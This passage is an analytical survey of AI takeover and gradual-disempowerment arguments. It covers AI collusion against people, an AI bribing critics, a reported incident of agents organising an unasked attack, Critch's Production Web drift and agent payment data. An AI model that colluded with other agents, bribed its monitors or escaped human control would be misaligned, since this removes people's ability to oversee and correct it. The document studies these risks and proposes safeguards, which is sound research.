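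*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) is more pessimistic. In its model, people influence AI through the resources they supply, such as labour and chips, and through the losses they can impose. If AIs become much more capable than people, both kinds of influence may shrink, and the partnership becomes unstable. In the three-player game, this would lower *v* from 80 towards 49.

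People could try to ensure that AIs would lose a lot in a conflict. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs more than people. The system would discourage an attack only if it could survive a first strike. Otherwise, it would be an obvious first target.

Competition between AIs might protect people even from AIs that would otherwise rob them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models people who can move between rival superintelligences, each of which can take what they produce. An AI that takes too much drives people away and loses future income. If A takes 60% and B takes 40%, people will move to B. However, A and B could agree to take 60% each, and then people would gain nothing by moving. Such an arrangement might not even require an explicit agreement, since some language models have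 kept prices high without exchanging messages.

The paper also considers people who cannot leave. They could threaten to produce only enough to live on, which would make it unprofitable to take more from them. This threat gives them some power, but only over an AI that wants what they produce. If the AI mainly wants their land or electricity, refusing to work will not protect them.

### Making collusion harder while there is time

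McCluskey expects an outcome somewhere between Yudkowsky's prediction and the hope that many AIs will keep each other in check, but is unsure which is closer. Evolution strongly favoured humans who could understand other people, whereas developers will probably put less weight on such skills in AI. McCluskey therefore doubts that AIs of roughly human ability will cooperate closely enough to act as one. If they don't, people would have an unknown amount of time, and perhaps enough bargaining power, to get some of their values into the goals the AIs eventually agree on. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is a reason for caution, since hundreds of agents organised an attack without anyone asking them to.

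McCluskey's preferred way to use the time draws on proposals by the researcher Eric Drexler. Developers could have several different AIs compete to propose solutions and have a variety of others criticise them. They could also start each task with a fresh copy that has no memory of earlier tasks, so it cannot repay a favour. If they give that copy only the information it needs, it may not recognise a chance to collude.

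Using several critics also makes bribery harder. If Yudkowsky's staple-maker faces one critic with an 80% chance of accepting its offer, it will usually succeed. If it faces five critics that decide independently, the chance that all five accept is only 33%. But five copies of one model would probably make the same decision, so the chance would move back towards 80%. The proposal depends on critics that differ enough to decide independently, and even models from different companies may share training data and weaknesses.

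McCluskey gives Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of giving people enough time to find a more stable solution with advice from AI. The drawbacks do not look prohibitive, but a typical developer may not accept them. For example, an AI purchasing agent that forgets every past order is harder to draw into a conspiracy, but it cannot remember which supplier sent thin cardboard.

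## Whether an economy of AI agents could drift away from people without anyone intending it

In the unintended form of premise 5, people could lose influence even if AI systems never agreed to take it from them. Companies might hand one decision after another to them for ordinary business reasons, until nobody could control the economy.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and every realistic way of regaining it. Under this definition, people could be disempowered even if they were numerous and rich. A firm's inability to work without its software would not qualify, as long as its owners or a government could still change course.

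### The Production Web

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described such a drift in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the main version of the story, it happens like this:

1. Technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use little of it fall behind, so all of them face pressure to adopt it.
2. The most automated companies reply faster, handle more deals and negotiate more inventively. They begin to trade among themselves in materials, property, construction and utilities, and with factories whose robots can build almost anything.
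3. Together, these companies can operate without supplies from anyone else. Software and robots replace their remaining workers, who leave with generous payments.
4. Goods become very cheap. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they would need to check on them.
5. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. Courts are little help, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods.
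6. People realise that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, but by then they depend on the factories and cannot shut them down.
7. Industry uses up or ruins farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

The ease with which machines deal with each other matters at step 2. Suppose an automated cement company has one truck, which can make one delivery a day. A builder with a human purchasing manager offers a profit of $500 per delivery but takes a day to confirm each order. The truck stands idle that day, so it earns $250 a day on average. An automated builder offers only $400 per delivery but confirms at once, so the cement company serves it first. The human-run builder now waits longer for cement, which gives it a reason to automate its purchasing.

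In other versions of Critch's story, engineers may lose their work before managers do. Banks may automate rather than lose the companies' business, and countries with loose rules may attract so many automated companies that stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it matters little who walks in front. Correcting a single company or AI system might therefore change very little.

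### Christiano's objection and Critch's answer

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what their principals want, asked how the shareholders in this story lose out. A company whose AI serves its shareholders would also automate fully, join the network and trade at full speed. It could then pay its profits to its owners, who could spend them on whatever they liked. Competition may force companies to produce and invest heavily, but it does not determine what people do with the proceeds. If farmland and water were running out, an AI that served its owners would work hard to secure them, and it would warn its board long before they ran out. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story must be badly misaligned, because they can identify actions that would be much better for their principals but are not motivated to take them.

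Critch replied that the drift could come from the boards' own instructions. At first, an automated chief executive meets its board regularly and adjusts to what the members want. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without meeting first. It may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree on this, so they are caught in a social dilemma.

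Christiano disagreed that such an AI was close to aligned. For him, a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent was a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants.

This dispute is partly about what to call the problem and partly about how much a company loses by staying answerable to people. Christiano thinks the loss is very small, and estimates that someone who saves 95% of their income in a world that saves 99% would see their share of the world's wealth fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the fall is nearer a third, which strengthens the point. Critch agrees that companies lose little in the long run by looking after people, but thinks that those that ignore human values gain a real advantage early on. Each gain might be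 too small to attract a regulator's attention, but together they would add up.

How far a company with human supervision falls behind one without it depends heavily on how much supervision slows its growth. In an invented example, two companies start at the same size, and the unsupervised one grows by 10% a year. If supervision reduces the other's growth to 9%, that company will be 63% as large as its rival after 50 years. If supervision reduces its growth to 5%, it will be about a tenth as large.

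Critch and Christiano also disagree about a version of premise 3. Critch expects the most production-minded parts of each society to cooperate very well with each other, and together to overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano asked why they would, since competition should favour an American manufacturer that sold its methods to Chinese competitors over one that gave them away. Critch answered that fast negotiators could find deals that help both sides, such as an agreement between two monopolies to charge each other less. Such deals are plausible, but shareholders on both sides would gain from them too, so they do not explain why people would lose.

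Another participant in the exchange argued that a few governments have enough power to force a slowdown, and would do so to avoid their own destruction if their AI advisers told them the truth. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, compared with at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system.

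Christiano's objection is strongest for people who own shares. Someone who lives on wages has no claim on an automated company's profits, however faithfully its AI serves the owners.

### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence institutions both deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and simply because institutions need them. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, so each has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. People easily overlook how much this need protects them, because no society has ever been without it.

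In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour makes up about 60%. People therefore account for most of the demand in the economy and most of the supply. If AI took over their work, they would lose their wages, and they would also lose much of their power as customers unless governments redistributed far more income.

States could become less responsive for similar reasons. Governments funded by oil revenue (*rentier states*) depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might do the same. It would also need fewer human police and soldiers, who can refuse an order to attack a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to depend less on people as well. Ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities. This limit would weaken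 if AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people might grow richer while AI systems made more and more of the economic decisions. In the more severe outcome, *absolute disempowerment*, people would struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looked wealthy.

A remedy for one problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people's spending, but it also leaves them relying on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

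### What easier dealing adds to replacement

Little of this argument requires AI systems to deal with each other. The same is true of the four economic pressures to adopt AI that Kulveit and colleagues list: competition between companies, the ease of copying software, lighter regulation of AI than of human labour, and falling investment in human skills.

If machines deal more easily with each other than with people, each company that automates gives its trading partners another reason to do the same. Suppose automated purchasing costs a firm $30,000 a year more than its human staff, but saves $1,000 a year for every 1% of its suppliers that have also automated. The firm would lose $10,000 a year by switching when 20% of its suppliers have automated, but gain $10,000 a year when 40% have. Adoption could therefore be slow at first and then very fast.

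The same arithmetic makes the change hard to reverse. Once every supplier has automated, a firm that brought back its human staff would save $30,000 and lose $100,000. This matters for premise 5, because a loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic way to undo it.

Trade between machines also leaves fewer people in a position to notice problems. A company with no human workers still hears from human buyers when its products get worse. If its buyers are machines too, a person may notice the problem only at the end of a long chain of sales. Companies that can supply each other also have less reason to worry about losing customers outside the group. Easier cooperation between machines could therefore make the drift faster and harder to stop, although replacing people with machines could by itself cause most of the losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

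### Resistance, ownership and other replies

People might resist such a drift. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that worsens the risks but none that restrains them. The society it describes slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which Jedlička finds implausible given history. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its effects, just as depositors can ruin a healthy bank because they expect it to fail. Fear of AI could cause political conflict well before automated companies were beyond anyone's control. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a *social singularity*, a sudden break caused by the expectation of very powerful AI.

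This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but not to expect a good outcome. Jedlička says only that the path could branch, reverse or jump. Kulveit and colleagues also anticipated part of the objection. They expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of their wealth on influencing politics and public opinion, and cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign as an example. That example supports both sides, since many governments eventually restricted smoking.

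Another reply relies on human ownership. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes placing AI agents within corporations that humans own, and considers the objection that this would speed up human disempowerment. It answers that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that a human owner will not want to spend the corporation's assets on an AI's private goals. It leaves other kinds of disempowerment to be addressed through politics.

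Not everyone accepts that ownership is enough. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) cites a 2025 essay titled *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. An owner can object to bad spending only after recognising it, and the board members in Critch's story could no longer recognise it.

The drift might also start while people are still formally in charge and sign every order. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete first with teams of people and AI assistants, and only later with autonomous agents. Such a team might win business because it is more efficient, even if its work reflects human values less well than the work of a person alone would, and the economy could then move away from what people want.

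### Designed and undesigned agent economies

Google DeepMind's *Virtual Agent Economies* sorts agent economies by two features. One is whether somebody designed the economy or it emerged as people adopted agents. The other is *permeability*, the extent to which the agent economy and the human economy affect each other. The table illustrates each combination.

| | Low permeability | High permeability |
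|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | A test market with play money | An organised market in which agents trade real goods, such as Anthropic's Project Deal |
| **Emergent** | Automated companies that trade mainly among themselves because people are too slow | Agents that buy and sell in the existing economy |

The paper expects the bottom-right combination by default. But it adds that if people and AI systems have practical difficulties dealing with each other, some separation could arise by itself, which would be exclusion on the scale of a whole economy.

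If an agent economy is highly permeable, meaning closely connected to the human economy, its failures can spread to people. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in the stock market. If agents ran a much larger part of the economy, a similar failure could hit ordinary jobs and savings before anyone could react. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests that agents could use a separate currency, with some human oversight when it is exchanged for ordinary money.

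A daily cap on converting agents' credits into dollars would protect people, but it could also hurt them. In an invented example, agents hold $1 billion in credits, and an exchange converts at most $10 million of credits a day. If a crash makes every agent try to sell, they can convert at most 1% of their credits on the first day, which gives regulators time to act. But a translator who earns credits from an agent has to use the same exchange. If requests total $50 million on a normal day and the exchange fills the same share of each one, the translator gets only a fifth of the dollars requested that day for rent.

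The exchange could reduce this harm by converting wages first. More generally, what can cross the boundary, and in which direction, matters. In Critch's story, the automated companies keep taking land and water from the human economy long after people have lost any influence over the companies. A safer boundary would stop crashes from spreading but let people's work, spending and instructions into the agent economy.

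No single company or government can decide how permeable the boundary is, because that depends on the choices of everyone who trades across it. *Virtual Agent Economies* therefore treats this as a collective action problem and a major obstacle to deliberately designing a separate agent economy.

### How much agents buy and sell

Investors are already funding services meant for agents. PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026) explains that existing search engines, browsers and phone lines assume a human user. Agents themselves spend far less. The best records of their spending come from x402, the protocol that builds payment into a web request, because its payments appear on public blockchains.

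According to Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026), the analytics company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments by the third quarter of 2026 on Base, the blockchain that carries most of them. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents. In late 2025, a new wallet typically made its first payment 73 days after receiving money, but by the third quarter of 2026 the delay was 18 minutes. This suggests developers had begun to use agents' wallets for routine work.

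However, ordinary scripts can also make payments through x402, so a payment need not come from an agent. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, examined $52.7 million of payments made on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge excluded addresses that paid themselves, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Only 0.6% to 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. Hodge's test assumes that agents pay varying prices, so it may miss an agent that uses one service repeatedly.

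Other researchers have produced different totals. Visa published an adjusted figure, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) matched payments to known intermediaries, and ASPERN's little-known tracking site, *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, counts money passing between agents. Their periods and methods differ, so the figures are not directly comparable.

| Source | What it measured | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
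| Hodge | All x402 payments found on three blockchains | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Hodge | The part that appears to come from agents | not given | $0.15–1.9 million |
| Visa | x402 payments after adjustment | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| *The Web4 Agent Economy* | x402 payments on Base | 11.6 million | $0.64 million |
| ASPERN | Payments between agents | not given | about $1.0 million |

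The number of payments is especially easy to inflate, because intermediaries cover the blockchain fees and a seller can pay itself almost for free. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports on a study of $44.1 million of payments on Base. The researchers classed 21% of the payments as fictitious and 64% as transfers within linked groups of accounts. They could trace only about $188,000 to an identifiable service, though up to $20.3 million might have been genuine. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, likewise found that nine tenths of the money on the payment rail it examined did not involve an agent.

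The trend is also less clear than the growing totals suggest. *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) reports that x402 volume fell by 93% during 2026. This is compatible with Chainalysis's steep curve, which shows a running total and so rises even when monthly volume falls. Hodge estimates that agents spend about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. By comparison, the 69 agents in Anthropic's office market made deals worth just over $4,000 in a week.

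These figures leave out purchases that agents arrange and companies then pay for by card or bank transfer, such as a $5,000 order of boxes negotiated by an agent. The figures are good evidence that agents have no large separate economy on public blockchains, but weak evidence about how many ordinary deals agents influence.

### Who owns the agents, and whether they hire people

People still supply the money. Grigera Naón describes developers funding the agents' wallets. ASPERN lists about 1.68 million agent registrations with 1.43 million distinct owners, but finds that 446 addresses make 87% of the agent payments it tracks. Registration is voluntary and nobody verifies ownership claims, so an outsider often cannot tell which person or company is behind a payment.

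None of these sources measures how often agents hire people. The purchases Grigera Naón lists are computing power, current information from the web, help from stronger AI models and tools that check code. Some of this money presumably reaches the people who own or work for the sellers, but the agent is buying from software.

Only parts of the Production Web are visible here. Agents do pay each other in digital currency without human approval, and Hodge warns that their payments are too small and too numerous for controls designed around human spending. But x402 leaves a public record of every payment, which the regulators in Critch's scenario no longer had. The agents are also buying tools for tasks that people gave them, and the figures show nothing like a group of companies that could supply all its own needs.

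### What still holds the drift back

Ownership is the most direct check on this drift. Around 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received more money within 30 days, so many agents would probably run out of funds soon if their owners stopped paying. EconoTimes reports that Amazon Web Services has added budget and time limits to its service for agent payments. Such limits work only while owners are willing to use them, and competition could lead owners to loosen them, as it led the boards in Critch's scenario to give up their meetings.

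Consumer demand also ties companies to people. A highly automated shop still has to sell things that people want, and its suppliers depend on those sales. This tie would weaken if people lost their wages and no other income replaced them.

Businesses can refuse to deal with agents. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon and JPMorgan block agents that can pay. Such refusals may last only until agents can prove whom they work for, or until their business becomes too valuable to turn away. Governments have stronger powers, because they can tax automated companies, require reports from them or close them. But a country may hesitate to use these powers if it expects the companies to move abroad in response.

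Human control of physical inputs may be the hardest safeguard to get around. Critch's companies become independent only once they have their own materials, construction, electricity and robots. Agents that buy web data for a few cents are very far from that. A government can cut off a data centre's power without understanding what its software is doing, as long as people still run the grid and hospitals can manage without the data centre.

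These brakes depend on one another. Owners need courts to protect their property, and courts need a government that enforces their decisions. If that government no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes, their legal right to own an automated company might protect them much less. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much AI spends without supervision. If part of the danger is that machines deal more easily with each other, tracking how much automated companies still trade with human-run companies would also be useful.
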